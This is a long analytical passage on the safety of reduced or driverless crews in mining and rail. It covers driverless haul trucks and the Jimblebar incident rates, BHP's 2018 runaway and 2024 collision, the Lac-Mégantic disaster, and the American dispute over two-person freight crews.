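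A driver getting back into a parked truck can look around before moving off. The mines had removed that check without a reliable replacement, although in 2015 the code had listed the hazard of restarting a truck remotely from somewhere without a proper view of the situation. These incidents are also evidence that some mines were not meeting the code's equivalence standard when communications failed.

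### Rain

The driverless trucks at Jimblebar could not detect a wet road, so they relied on traction controls and on people in the mine setting a lower speed limit in the control system. A human driver can see that a road is wet, slow down and warn others by radio.

In March 2019 heavy rain fell at BHP's Jimblebar mine before anyone had imposed a speed limit. An empty truck lost its grip and slid into the path of a loaded one. They collided at speeds of about 14 and 27 km/h, and nobody was hurt. AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* reports that BHP attributed the missing speed limit to the sudden change in the weather. The regulator ordered the mine to put adequate controls in place while it investigated.

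Nine other incidents in the state's summaries involved a loss of traction on a wet road. In one of them, in May 2018, a truck slid down a ramp, turned sideways and rolled onto its cab side, with nobody in the cab. Three months later, at a mine where the trucks had drivers, a man died when he lost control of a loaded truck on a ramp and hit the bank at the bottom, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267*. Driverless trucks may well slide more often, but the mining companies' best argument is that there is no driver in the cab to be killed.

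### One controller and three dozers

Controllers are supposed to deal with what the machines miss, but they may be looking at something else. In May 2019, a trainee at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales was controlling three partly automated bulldozers under the supervision of an experienced operator. The trainee's main screen showed the dozer that needed attention at that moment, and the others appeared in small pictures at the side.

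An excavator was working behind the dozers. One of its position systems was broken and the other had never been fitted, so neither the dozers nor the controller could locate it. The excavator's driver thought all the dozers had moved away during the lunch break. While the trainee was looking into a fault on one dozer, another reversed into the excavator and pushed it about 1.5 metres. The dozer kept hitting the excavator as it moved towards its programmed position, until its tracks slipped and the system stopped it about 14 seconds after the first contact. The excavator's driver was unhurt.

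The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) found that the drivers and controllers had discussed their plans after lunch but had not said where each dozer would be. A bank of earth that should have separated the machines was also missing. Having a second person at the control station did not help. A controller with more dozers to supervise would have less time to look at each. Haight and Burgess-Limerick list this wider span of control among the risks of automation, along with having fewer people around to notice something odd.

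### Counting incidents at Jimblebar

Pascoe's PhD thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), the first study of its kind, compared the causes of incidents at one mine with the experiences of people who worked there. Pascoe and two supervisors published the analysis of incidents as *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022). They did not name the mine, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify it as Jimblebar. A companion article, *From truck driver to systems engineer* (2023), draws on interviews with 25 employees about the work that remained for people.

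The researchers took incident reports from the mine's database for the financial years 2014 to 2018, when the mine was changing from staffed to driverless trucks. They classified 1,223 reports by hand and found 998 that involved a truck. Their first search missed some driverless incidents they already knew about. The mine had recorded many of these as having a financial rather than a safety impact, presumably because a collision between two driverless trucks damages only property. Counting only safety reports would therefore have made the driverless trucks look better than they were.

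The researchers found 968 incidents per million hours for trucks with drivers and 866 for driverless trucks, which is about a tenth lower. If the two kinds of truck were equally prone to incidents, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

The paper also breaks down the incidents with staffed trucks, which allows a closer comparison. The hours in the table below are calculated from the published rates. The last row also uses Haight and Burgess-Limerick's figure that 27% of the driverless incidents were losses of traction on wet roads.

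| | Trucks with drivers | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Approximate hours driven | 585,000 | 499,000 |
| Incidents per million hours | 968 | 866 |
| Incidents per million hours, leaving out injuries to truck drivers | 735 | 866 |
| Slides per million hours | 34 | about 230 |

Of the 566 incidents, 136 were injuries to truck drivers, often back and neck strains from rough roads and heavy loading. Automation eliminated these injuries, along with the 74 cases in which one haul truck failed to give way to another. But excluding driver injuries, the driverless trucks had a higher incident rate than trucks with drivers, and they slid about seven times as often. Part of that difference may come from better recording, since the control system logs when a truck leaves its lane, while a driver may not report a slight skid.

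Pascoe and colleagues concluded that automation had changed the mine's risks without eliminating them. Others have drawn a more favourable conclusion from the paper's annual incident rate, which fell from 589 per million hours in 2014 to 51 in 2018. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite this fall of more than 90%, and *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) presents it as an example of how much safer driverless trucks are.

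The paper's yearly figures are inconsistent with its overall rate of 921 incidents per million hours, because the highest yearly rate was 858 and an average cannot exceed the highest value in it. Almost all of the fall also came in the last year, when the rate dropped from 540 to 51. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 90% figure is poor evidence, and the direct comparison between the two kinds of truck is better.

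### Who is still exposed

The companies' own figures are more favourable. BHP told investors in 2022 that Jimblebar had 75% fewer collisions than its mines with staffed trucks. Rio Tinto reported 0.27 near misses per million truck-hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its other sites.

Both comparisons are between different mines. Most of Rio Tinto's driverless sites are in Australia, so the figures may partly compare Australian mines with mines elsewhere. BHP also claims a 65% fall in potentially fatal events across its Western Australian iron-ore business between 2018 and 2022, but it was also fitting anti-collision equipment to its staffed vehicles, which probably explains part of the fall. Even so, the sites would have to differ greatly to account for the whole tenfold difference.

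The rates also depend on which events are counted. The staffed trucks at Jimblebar failed to give way to each other about 127 times per million hours, so Rio Tinto must have been counting something much rarer.

The companies also count incidents per hour of truck operation. With staffed trucks, each of those hours is an hour that a driver spends in the cab. With driverless trucks, the people at risk are in other vehicles or on foot, and their exposure is the time they spend near the trucks. In an invented example, a mine has ten injuries a year, eight to truck drivers and two to other workers. After automation it has four, all to other workers. Total injuries have fallen by 60%, but injuries to the people still working in the pit have doubled.

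Nobody has published the rate of collisions and near misses between trucks and people per hour that people spend in the driverless area, which would settle whether this has happened. The Jimblebar study gives some reason for concern. Machines clearing up around the excavators had the most incidents. The control system can move a truck's lane from one side of an excavator to the other, so a bulldozer driver not watching the screen could find a truck arriving in a space that had been clear.

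Fatal accidents are too rare to show whether driverless haul trucks are safer. Western Australia had five fatal haul-truck accidents between 2000 and 2012, about one every two and a half years. Even if every haul truck in the state had become driverless at once, it would have taken about eight years without a fatal haul-truck accident to show, by the rule of three, that the rate had fallen. None of the driverless-truck incidents that Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe killed anybody, which is encouraging, but the fleets were small for much of the period.

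Automated loaders in underground mines usually work in areas closed to all other people and vehicles, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from them. There have been mistakes, such as starting a machine while somebody was at another rock face in the same closed area. Still, closing the area protects people without relying on sensors to detect them. Open pits can't fully do the same, because people work there in excavators and water carts.

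### Ore trains without drivers

The mining companies of the Pilbara, the iron-ore region in the north-west of Western Australia, also own the railways that carry ore to the coast. The code of practice for driverless mining does not cover trains, which the Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator regulates. In May 2018 the office accredited Rio Tinto's driverless trains, known as AutoHaul. Accreditation means the regulator has judged that a company has the competence and capacity to manage its own risks. Later that year a train with nobody aboard carried ore 280 km to port.

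About 50 driverless trains have been in regular use since 2019. Safe to Work's *What are the safety values of autonomous mining vehicles* counts three derailments, including one in June and one in September 2022. In the most recent, about 30 wagons overturned and damaged almost 700 metres of track. The magazine presented the lack of injuries as a benefit of driverless operation, but that is true only if the derailment would have hurt a driver, who would have been in the leading locomotive rather than the wagons. The derailments are also little evidence of whether a driver would have made the trains safer, because that depends on the cause of each derailment. A driver can do nothing about a wheel that breaks without warning but might feel a rough section of track and report it.

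### BHP's runaway

BHP kept one driver on each of its ore trains. In the early hours of 5 November 2018, a connector separated on a train of 268 wagons, nearly 3 km long, and cut the electrical link that controlled its brakes. The brakes came on automatically and the train stopped on a slope. The driver radioed the controller, got out and began setting the handbrakes from the front. A track gang set off to help from the other end but, according to Rail Express' *Crew went to wrong train prior to BHP derailment*, went to the wrong train.

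The driver had missed one step, which was to move a handle in the cab to its emergency position. This would have let the air out of the brake pipe and held the brakes on by air pressure stored in each wagon. Instead, only the electrical system was holding them on, and on the disconnected wagons it was running on batteries. Its designers had set it to release the brakes after 60 minutes. The driver was still beside the track when the hour was up and the train rolled away.

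An automatic protection system detected the movement and requested braking, but it could not release the air when the electrical brakes were not working. Nobody was aboard, as with the oil train that destroyed the centre of Lac-Mégantic in Canada in 2013. The train reached 162 km/h. After 91 km, controllers deliberately derailed it by switching it to another track at speed. The wreck destroyed two locomotives, 245 wagons and 2 km of track, but injured nobody.

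BHP first blamed driver error for the runaway and a brake problem for the later derailment, according to Engineering News' *BHP blames driver error, brake problem for runaway train wreck*. Mining Journal's *BHP train crash driver sacked* reported that the company dismissed the driver before Christmas. The official investigators took more than three years and criticised the company more heavily. The ATSB's *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022) found that BHP had added the electrical brakes to the old ones without working out how they would interact with the protection system in certain faults. The emergency procedure relied on the driver's memory, with almost nothing to cross-check it, and BHP had not clearly explained to drivers why the handle mattered.

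A second driver could have cross-checked the procedure. One driver could also have stayed in the cab while the other set handbrakes, and might have moved the handle as soon as the train began to roll. Having someone in the cab is a stronger argument for a second person than the usual one, because it does not depend on one driver noticing the other's mistake. But a larger crew does not guarantee that the handbrakes will be set, since none of the five people present at Helena in 1989 set one.

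BHP chose a remote check instead. The driver must now fill in a form listing the actions taken and confirm them with the controller before leaving the cab. The controller cannot see the handle and has to accept the driver's answer, much as the instructor at West Wickham would have accepted the trainee's. The form is still a sensible remedy for a forgotten step, since filling it in should remind the driver.

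### Four alerts

On the night of 1 March 2024, staff divided another BHP ore train in two at Mooka, south of Port Hedland, and gave each half a driver. Before dawn both halves were queuing to unload at the port, on a stretch of track without signals where drivers had to keep their distance by sight. When the first train moved up, the second driver followed, meaning to stop 200 metres behind it, but kept accelerating to 12 km/h and ran into its rear. Nobody was hurt, and neither train was damaged.

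The locomotive had a vigilance system, a successor to the dead-man's pedal. If the driver touched none of the controls for 70 seconds, lights began to flash. A tone started five seconds later, and after 90 seconds the brakes came on unless the driver had pressed a button. In the minutes before the collision, the driver pressed the button four times, the last time 14 seconds before impact. The driver remembered none of this and thought they must have had a microsleep, a lapse into sleep lasting a few seconds.

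The ATSB's *Low-speed collision between trains MO5519A and MO5519B* (2024) concluded that a tired person can acknowledge such alerts by reflex. The ATSB had already identified this weakness after two freight trains collided in 2019. The system can detect a driver who has collapsed or left the cab, but not one who is barely awake.

BHP proposed sounding the alerts at random intervals and requiring different responses to consecutive ones. The second change looks more promising. The driver had pressed the button only after the tone began each time, about 78 to 80 seconds into the cycle, so they were reacting to the tone rather than anticipating it. They might have reacted to a randomly timed tone by the same reflex, but having to press a different button would take some thought.

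A second person in the cab would have had more than four minutes to notice that the train was approaching another one, and would probably have spoken up. But two people on the same run of night shifts can both be tired. After the 2018 runaway, the ATSB found that BHP's rosters were likely to leave drivers short of sleep, and ATSB (2022) classed the problem as only partially addressed because the shift pattern had hardly changed. The ATSB did not blame the roster for the 2024 collision. That driver had just returned from a month's leave and had enough time to sleep, but was sleeping badly, with the light on, after two spider bites in company accommodation.

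AutoHaul removes this danger because its trains have no driver to fall asleep. For its own trains, BHP added face-to-face fatigue assessments and an extra check-in during each shift. These measures may identify some tired drivers, but they might have missed this one, who felt wide awake that night and saw no reason to ask for an assessment.

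## Lac-Mégantic and the approval of one-person freight trains, 2009–2014

On 6 July 2013, an oil train ran into the middle of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. Much as in BHP's runaway, a driver working alone had stopped the train on a slope, and nobody was aboard when it began to move. Its operator, the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA), had removed the second crew member from that route a year earlier, after discussing the change for three years with Transport Canada, the federal department that regulates railways.

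### From 69 conditions to none

Only one other federally regulated railway in Canada had run freight trains with one person. The Quebec North Shore & Labrador began doing so in 1996, without seeking an exemption from rules written for two people, and had a collision on the second day. Investigators found that one-person operation had contributed to the collision because the railway had not properly analysed the change or put effective safeguards in place. Transport Canada then required managers, employees and officials to agree on conditions that would make one person as safe as two before the railway could resume one-person operation. They agreed on 69 conditions, including at least 120 hours of training, closer supervision and devices to detect nearby trains and track vehicles. This history comes from the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, the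 official investigation of the Lac-Mégantic accident.

The conditions applied to that railway alone. Transport Canada suggested that the Railway Association of Canada, the industry body that drafts the operating rules, write conditions for all railways. The department rejected the association's first proposal in 1998 because it did not ensure equivalent safety. In 2000 the association issued guidelines instead. Railways were supposed to give the department 60 days' notice, assess the risks and monitor the results, but they were not obliged to.

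The decisive change came in 2008, in a general revision of the rule book. Some rules required the engineer and the conductor to comply jointly, so that each could catch the other's mistakes. A new clause in General Rule M let the crew member on a one-person train carry out these rules alone. Unions had 90 days to comment and a two-day meeting, and Transport Canada approved the revision. Railways could then run one-person trains without applying for an exemption, which the department could have refused.

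### What MMA submitted

MMA had first raised the idea in 2003. Transport Canada recommended the other railway's arrangements as a model, but MMA considered the 69 conditions unattainable and dropped the plan in Canada. In December 2004 it began running one-person trains in the United States. The American regulator, the FRA, found out in 2006 and let MMA continue on condition that the railway write operating instructions.

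In June 2009, after the rule change, MMA sent Transport Canada a risk assessment and proposed to start with the 23 miles between the Maine border and Lac-Mégantic. It cited its American experience and argued that people are more attentive when they work alone, which Sagan's idea of social shirking would predict. Transport Canada replied with concerns that MMA had not consulted employees about the risks and had problems with rule compliance, fatigue and track maintenance. The department again recommended the other railway's approach.

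MMA began anyway in May 2010. It called the short route a test-bed but chose no performance measures and set up no formal monitoring. American crews sometimes ran one-person trains beyond the agreed limits when the weather or a breakdown made it convenient. MMA later cited this experience to reassure the department, although the test could have shown little except that no serious accident had happened yet.

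Most of the recorded objections came from officials. Transport Canada's Quebec office repeatedly doubted that MMA was a suitable candidate for one-person trains. In May 2010, the FRA took part in an informal review of MMA's American operations. The reviewers found no written emergency plan and raised concerns about fatigue, supervision and rule compliance. MMA's employees agreed to one-person trains in a new collective agreement in April 2012.

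In December 2011 MMA announced that it would extend one-person trains west to Farnham, about 125 miles from Lac-Mégantic. Transport Canada asked for a new risk assessment, and MMA produced one that identified 16 risks. The precautions included having the engineer call the controller at least every 30 minutes and allowing him to stop the train for a 20-minute nap.

The assessment did not consider one person securing a train alone at the end of a shift. Everyone had concentrated on trains in motion. The rule book already covered parked trains, but those rules had developed around two-person crews. On MMA's two-person trains, the conductor decided how many hand brakes were needed and applied them, and both crew members were responsible for the result. An accident at Nanticoke, Ontario, in February 2009 should have drawn attention to the problem. A train with a three-person crew ran away after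 one crew member had secured it alone on a slope and left.

### Whether Transport Canada could have refused

In February 2012 Transport Canada told MMA that it did not approve one-person operation, meaning that no approval was necessary and MMA had only to comply with the existing rules. One-person trains started running to Farnham in July, and the department learned of them at the end of August.

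The department could also order the industry to write a new rule, and its inspectors could issue orders against an immediate threat to safety. In its defence, a staffing plan that complied with the rules was hard to call an immediate threat, and its officials had asked for risk assessments that the law did not clearly require. Their failure to check whether MMA had done what it promised is harder to excuse. The company had planned about four hours of training for each engineer, but several, including the one on the accident train, got a short briefing in a manager's office instead. The half-hourly calls did not always happen either.

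Transport Canada also lacked a method for judging such proposals. It started research on one in April 2009, planning to finish that October, but the work took until March 2012. The National Research Council of Canada concluded that cutting a crew to one person makes a railway less safe unless its operations and technology change too. It recommended a two-year pilot with detailed monitoring. The department issued guidance to its inspectors in March 2013, eight months after the trains started running to Farnham.

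Under the Australian approach, by contrast, a regulator accredits a specific one-person operation, and the railway needs new accreditation if it adds, for example, trains of dangerous goods. MMA made such a change in Canada, where its carloads of dangerous goods rose by 280% between 2011 and 2012, almost entirely because of crude oil. It did not formally assess the risks of the increase.

### The night of 5–6 July 2013

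The train left Farnham in the early afternoon with five locomotives, a special-purpose caboose, a box car and 72 tank cars holding 7.7 million litres of crude oil. The previous autumn, MMA had repaired the leading locomotive's engine with a material too weak for the job, because a standard repair would have cost more and taken longer. Another engineer had reported the engine surging the day before, but MMA kept the locomotive in service.

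At about 10:50 p.m. the engineer stopped at Nantes on the main line, which slopes down to Lac-Mégantic, about seven miles away. MMA usually left the train there overnight for another crew to collect. The siding alongside had a derail, a device that forces runaway cars off the track, but MMA was using the siding to store cars.

Locomotives have their own air brakes, separate from those of the train. Air pressure holds these brakes on, so they weaken as air leaks out unless a running engine replaces it. The engineer applied them and then set seven hand brakes, on the five locomotives, the caboose and the box car, but none on the tank cars. MMA's instructions called for at least nine hand brakes on a train of that length. The engineer shut down four locomotives and left the faulty one running.

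He then had to test whether the hand brakes alone could hold the train, which meant releasing all the air brakes. He released the train's air brakes but left the locomotives' air brakes on. The train did not move, and he concluded that it was secure. The Board later calculated that holding the train on that slope took about 146,700 pounds of force.

| | Locomotive air brakes | Hand brakes | Total |
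|---|---|---|---|
| During the engineer's test | 215,500 | 48,600 | 264,100 |
| During a correct test | 0 | 48,600 | 48,600 |
| When the train began to roll | 97,400 | 48,600 | 146,000 |

In a correct test the train would have started to move, and he would have known to set more hand brakes. One of the seven he had set was defective and had no effect. The Board estimated that he needed between 15 and 20, so even MMA's minimum of nine would not have held the train.

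At 11:05 the engineer phoned the controller in Farnham to report the train secure. He then told a second controller, in Bangor, Maine, that the leading locomotive was producing a lot of smoke. He expected the smoke to settle down, and they agreed to leave the locomotive until morning. When his taxi arrived, drops of oil from the locomotive landed on the windshield, and the taxi driver asked the engineer whether he should really leave it like that. The engineer said he had told the company.

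Someone reported a fire on the train at 11:40. Following railway instructions, firefighters put it out by cutting off the engine's fuel and then switched off the electrical breakers. When a locomotive loses power, its vigilance system normally applies the brakes along the whole train. On this locomotive, the system was connected directly to the battery, so it stayed on and did not apply the brakes.

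Around midnight the Farnham controller phoned the engineer, who asked whether he should go back and start another locomotive. The controller told him that a track foreman was on the way and that the locomotives could wait until morning. Calling the engineer back would have interrupted his required rest and delayed the morning's train. The foreman, who had no background in operating locomotives, reported that all the engines were off, and the controller told him to leave things as they were.

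Air pressure was now falling by about 1 pound per square inch a minute, too slowly to trigger the valves on the cars, which respond only to a drop of about 3 pounds a minute or more. The tank cars' brakes therefore never came on, while the locomotives' brakes grew weaker. The train began to roll at 12:58 a.m.

The train reached 65 mph and derailed on a curve near the centre of Lac-Mégantic at about 1:15. Sixty-three tank cars left the track and spilled about 6 million litres of oil, which caught fire and exploded. The accident killed 47 people, destroyed 40 buildings and forced about 2,000 people to leave their homes. At 1:48 the engineer phoned the controller to say the whole downtown was on fire. He said it could not be his train, because he had left his secured at Nantes.

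### What the Board concluded about crew size

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada listed 18 causes and contributing factors, and crew size was not among them. Eleven were about the parked train, its equipment and the derailment, including the insufficient hand brakes and the incorrect test. Four were about MMA's management, and three were about Transport Canada's oversight. When the report came out in August 2014, the Board's chair, Wendy Tadros, said that the causes went "far beyond the actions of any single person", according to UPI (2014).

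The Board addressed crew size under "other findings", where it stated that "it could not be concluded whether" one-person operation had contributed to the incorrect securing of the train or to the decision to leave the faulty locomotive running. It also found that a railway that adopts one-person trains without identifying and reducing all the risks will not match the safety of a larger crew. If no regulator has to approve the railway's plans, the Board added, such trains may run without all the necessary defences.

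The Board was much firmer about training and supervision, and named MMA's failures in both as a cause. The company's exams repeatedly covered the minimum number of hand brakes but never how to test them, and some employees took the exams home. Supervisors had checked the engineer's work 97 times since 2009. Seven of the checks concerned hand brakes, but none covered the test and none took place at Nantes. In the United States, supervisors checked the test twice in 2012, and the employees failed both times.

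### Would a conductor have helped?

The Board's survey of MMA crews provides the best evidence that removing the conductor mattered. Two-person crews consistently set at least the minimum number of hand brakes at Nantes, while some engineers working alone admitted to setting fewer. This counts against MMA's argument that people take more care when they are alone. Lack of time does not explain the difference, since shutting down four locomotives and setting 18 hand brakes took about 17 minutes in the Board's trials, only eight minutes longer than with seven.

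A conductor would also have seen the smoke. The engineer had been awake for more than 17 hours, and the only person with him who questioned his decision to leave the faulty engine running was a taxi driver. A qualified colleague might have persuaded him to shut that engine down and leave another running, in which case the locomotives' brakes would probably have held until morning.

The opposing argument is that the other failures were enough to cause the accident with any crew. A conductor who insisted on nine hand brakes would not have prevented it. Only a correct brake test would have revealed that more were needed, and the Board thought the engineer would probably have done the test wrong even with a conductor present. He left the locomotive brakes on during the test, as other MMA engineers did. He had made about 60 eastbound trips in the previous year, about 40 of them with a conductor,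 and the Board found that he had often used these brakes at Nantes. If his conductors noticed the problem, they did not get him to stop. Their check was probably far from independent, because they worked under the same weak training and supervision. A conductor would also have gone to the hotel, leaving nobody aboard when the train moved.

Equipment could also have held the train. Two of the locomotives that the engineer shut down could restart themselves when air pressure fell, but he did not know of MMA's instruction to leave them on. The Board thought the train's own air brakes would probably have held it if he had left them applied, but MMA's instructions did not allow this after a hand-brake test.

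The second argument is the stronger one on the hand brakes but is weaker on the smoking locomotive, where one sensible objection might have been enough. The Board did not go so far as to say that the accident would have happened with any crew.

Asking the engineer how he had set and tested the hand brakes would also have been cheaper than employing a conductor. In a call a few hours after the accident, an assistant manager heard how many hand brakes the engineer had set and immediately said it was not enough. The Farnham controller, who had taken the engineer's call at 11:05, said in the same call as the assistant manager that crews should test hand brakes with the other brakes released. Hindsight may have influenced both men's answers, but MMA evidently had people who knew what to ask, and its procedures did not require them to ask it.

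The company's experience at Nantes would not have warned anybody either. MMA had left trains there on most nights for about a year without a runaway. By the rule of three, 350 nights without a runaway rule out only a rate above about one in 120 nights. Even that limit is too generous, because a running locomotive had kept the air brakes on during those nights, so the hand brakes had never had to hold a train alone.

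### The two-person rule and what followed

Seventeen days after the accident, Transport Canada issued an emergency directive (Transport Canada, 2013) requiring at least two qualified people to operate any train with loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. The directive also prohibited railways from leaving such a train unattended on a main line. The Board reported more than a year later and never found that the crew requirement would have prevented the accident. The requirement was still a reasonable precaution, because the department did not yet know what had gone wrong and another oil train might have run away in the meantime.

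The minister also ordered the railways to write permanent rules on crew size that took account of technology, speed, train length and cargo. The clause that Transport Canada approved in December 2013 depends only on cargo, requiring two crew members on any freight train carrying at least one loaded tank car of dangerous goods. Transport Canada's published text of General Rule M includes both this clause and the one from 2008, so the rule still allowed one person on other freight trains. In the United States, the FRA announced in April 2014 that it would propose its own two-person rule.

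The railways also rewrote the rule on securing trains. An employee who leaves a train must now confirm with another employee how they secured it, whatever the size of the crew. This comes closest to replacing the check that MMA had removed, and it takes just a phone call. It will work only if the other employee asks how many hand brakes are on and how they were tested, because MMA's engineer had also phoned to say that his train was secure, and believed that it was.

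The Board thought parts of the new rule were worse than the old one. During some switching work, crews could leave cars held only by air brakes for up to two hours on a slope steeper than the one at Nantes. The train at Nantes had run away an hour after its engine stopped. The rule also dropped the ban on leaving dangerous goods unattended on a main line. The Board made five recommendations after the accident, and none concerned crew size. One was for physical defences against runaways, such as wheel chocks and derails, which work even if the crew has made a mistake.

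A minimum crew size also does not guarantee that either person can catch the other's errors. In 2016, 74 rail cars rolled uncontrolled for about three miles in Ontario after a railway paired two junior employees. Both were qualified, but neither had much experience with the assignment. Nobody was hurt. The government cited the case when it proposed new training rules in Canada Gazette's *Railway Personnel Training and Qualifications Regulations* (2024), because the existing regulations did not require a newly qualified employee to work with an experienced one.

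Canada has revised its rail operating rules several times since 2013. Uncontrolled movements of trains and cars became more common after 2015 and reached 78 in 2019, and a 2022 revision added requirements to protect against them. The wording of the 2013 crew-size clauses may also have changed and is best checked against the current edition, Transport Canada's *Canadian Rail Operating Rules* (2025), which dates from 28 January.

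## The American dispute over two-person freight crews, 2014–2026

The average crew of an American train fell from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, and no federal regulation set a minimum. On a typical freight train today, the engineer does nearly everything that controls the train's movement. The conductor leads the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with problems such as mechanical faults. This history comes from the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), an appeals-court decision on whether railroads may remove the conductor too.

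The dispute began with the Lac-Mégantic accident. A month later, in August 2013, the FRA asked an advisory committee whether crew size affects safety. That December, an oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota, and caught fire. The committee's working group failed to agree on any recommendations by its deadline of 1 April 2014, and the FRA decided to write a rule anyway.

*Train Crew Staffing*, which the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) published in March 2016, proposed requiring at least two people on every train, with exceptions for operations the agency considered low-risk. It would have let most railroads that had run one-person trains since before 2015 continue doing so. The FRA admitted that it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It had not collected enough information about crew size, which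 accident investigations seldom discussed.

The agency relied instead on the two accidents and on six research reports. Neither accident was good evidence that a second person works as a check. The Canadian investigators could not conclude that one-person operation had contributed to Lac-Mégantic, and the two trains at Casselton had crews of two and three. The FRA was more impressed by the "heroic actions" crew members took to contain the fire after the Casselton collision, which are a reason to want a second person in an emergency.

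### What the crew studies found

The FRA had sponsored five of the six reports, and the other was a synthesis of several studies by the Transportation Research Board. The reports examined jobs rather than accidents. One described the engineer and conductor as a "joint cognitive system", meaning the two share the work of noticing, remembering and deciding. Others covered fatigue, teamwork and the skills a passenger-train conductor needs. Two dealt with new train-control technology, which might give conductors more to think about and change their job in ways nobody could yet predict.

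A regulator can learn from studies like these which functions would be lost without the conductor, but not how often the conductor catches an error that the engineer would otherwise have missed. A researcher who hears a conductor remind the engineer of a speed limit does not know whether the engineer would have remembered it anyway. Crew members who share an understanding of the situation can also make the same mistakes.

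Judge Elizabeth Branch, dissenting in the Eleventh Circuit case, noted that none of the six reports had data showing that two-person crews were safer. A simulator trial with planted errors, like Skitka's with student pilots, could have compared engineers working alone with engineers and conductors working together.

### The withdrawal and the comparisons from abroad

In May 2019 the FRA withdrew its proposal. It said that its accident data did not show that one-person trains were less safe, and that it knew of no accident involving a one-person train that a second crew member could have prevented. It now called the link between crew size and the two accidents "tangential at best". It argued that a lone engineer with a good plan could have responded just as well at Casselton. The agency also feared that a crew-size rule would hold back automation, which it expected to reduce human error.

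Ronald Batory, who then led the FRA, thought that information from the industry outweighed the anecdotes in public comments. According to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*, he cited a study by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman that found no concrete evidence that trains with two-person crews were safer. The Association of American Railroads (AAR), which represents the major freight railroads, had commissioned the study.

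The railroads drew their comparisons from countries where freight trains routinely run with one person. These comparisons are valuable because they rest on so much experience. If one-person trains were several times as dangerous, people in a country that ran them for millions of miles a year would probably have noticed.

A smaller difference would be much harder to detect because the trains and railways also differ. European freight trains are seldom longer than about 750 metres, while the longest American ones are nearly 3 miles (4.8 km), according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024). A lone engineer who has to inspect the last car might walk ten minutes each way in Europe and an hour or more each way in the United States, with nobody in the cab. BHP's ore trains in Australia are a closer match to American ones, and the company's 2018 runaway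 began while the only driver was out setting hand brakes. That runaway shows a hazard that experience with shorter European trains might not reveal, although a single accident is not enough to establish an accident rate.

Oliver Wyman's finding of no concrete evidence also falls well short of what a non-inferiority trial would have to show.

### How little an accident-free record excludes

American experience could not fill the gap because the largest railroads, known as Class I, have at least two people on all their main-line trains. One-person freight trains have run only on smaller railroads.

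A short line that runs one train a day out and back along 50 miles of track, 250 days a year, covers 25,000 train-miles a year. After ten years with no accidents, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 12 accidents per million train-miles. The national rate for accidents caused by human factors was 1.34 per million in 2022, so the short line's underlying rate could be nine times the national rate even though it has had no accidents.

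To show by this method that its rate was no higher than 1.34, the railroad would have to run about 2.2 million train-miles without an accident, which would take 90 years. Forty such railroads could together cover the distance in a little over two years, but if their trains were exactly as safe as the average, they would have only a 5% chance of doing so without an accident. To test for equal safety, the railroads would therefore have to count their accidents and compare the rate with that of similar two-person trains, instead of relying on an accident-free record.

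Disasters are too rare for any such count to show whether one-person trains have more of them. The FRA's accident figures imply that American trains run roughly 600 million miles a year. If two-person trains had one disaster every ten years, one-person trains would have to run 18 billion miles without one, equal to 30 years of the whole country's traffic, to show that they did no worse.

The FRA was not collecting the data needed to compare accident rates by crew size. Its accident form recorded how many people were on the train but not how many were in the controlling cab. Accident investigators at the NTSB recommended adding the second number after an Amtrak train derailed in Pennsylvania in 2015. Neither number can be used to calculate an accident rate without matching mileage figures.

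Opponents of a rule cited the NTSB's recommendation as a reason to gather data first. The Eleventh Circuit replied that the NTSB had never asked the FRA to delay regulating. Delay would also have produced little data unless more railroads began running one-person trains, which was the change in dispute. Shipping regulators had created the same problem when they stopped the trials of sole look-outs.

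### Opposite conclusions from similar evidence

With its 2019 withdrawal, the FRA also tried to stop states from setting their own minimum crew sizes. Unions challenged the withdrawal, and in 2021 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, set it aside. The judges reasoned that the FRA had in effect authorised one-person crews nationwide without proper notice, and that it had neither answered the safety concerns most commenters raised nor justified overriding the states. The lack of data that the FRA had given as a reason not to forbid one-person crews therefore also counted against permitting them everywhere.

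The FRA had called its own data inconclusive. But the AAR said the judges had rejected "robust data" in favour of personal opinions, according to FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA’s actions on train crew size*.

The agency started again under President Biden. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2022) drew about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour, and the final rule followed in April 2024. The agency had largely the same evidence as before but read it differently:

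| Evidence | FRA in 2019 | FRA in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accident data | They do not show that one-person trains are less safe | They are too thin to put a value on the rule's benefits, but waiting for accidents is wrong |
| Six research reports | They raise issues for railroads to consider | They show what a train loses without somebody to notice and correct errors |
| Public comments | Industry information outweighs the anecdotes | First-hand accounts support the research |
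| New technology | Automation will reduce human error | The technology is still unproven and does only part of the conductor's job |

The FRA said it had given too little weight in 2019 to the concerns in the research. It also pointed to longer trains, more accidents caused by human factors and uncertainty about new technology. Branch found little of this new. The evidence on train length came from a government study published in the same month as the withdrawal, with data that ended in 2017. The evidence on technology came from a 2009 report, one of the original six.

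The accident figures were newer. Between 2013 and 2022, accidents caused by human factors rose from 0.95 to 1.34 per million train-miles, an increase of 41%. Over roughly the same period, main-track accidents that the FRA attributed to errors in handling or assembling trains rose from 28 a year to between 36 and 77. (The agency gave the increase as 28.6% to 75%, but 77 is 175% more than 28.)

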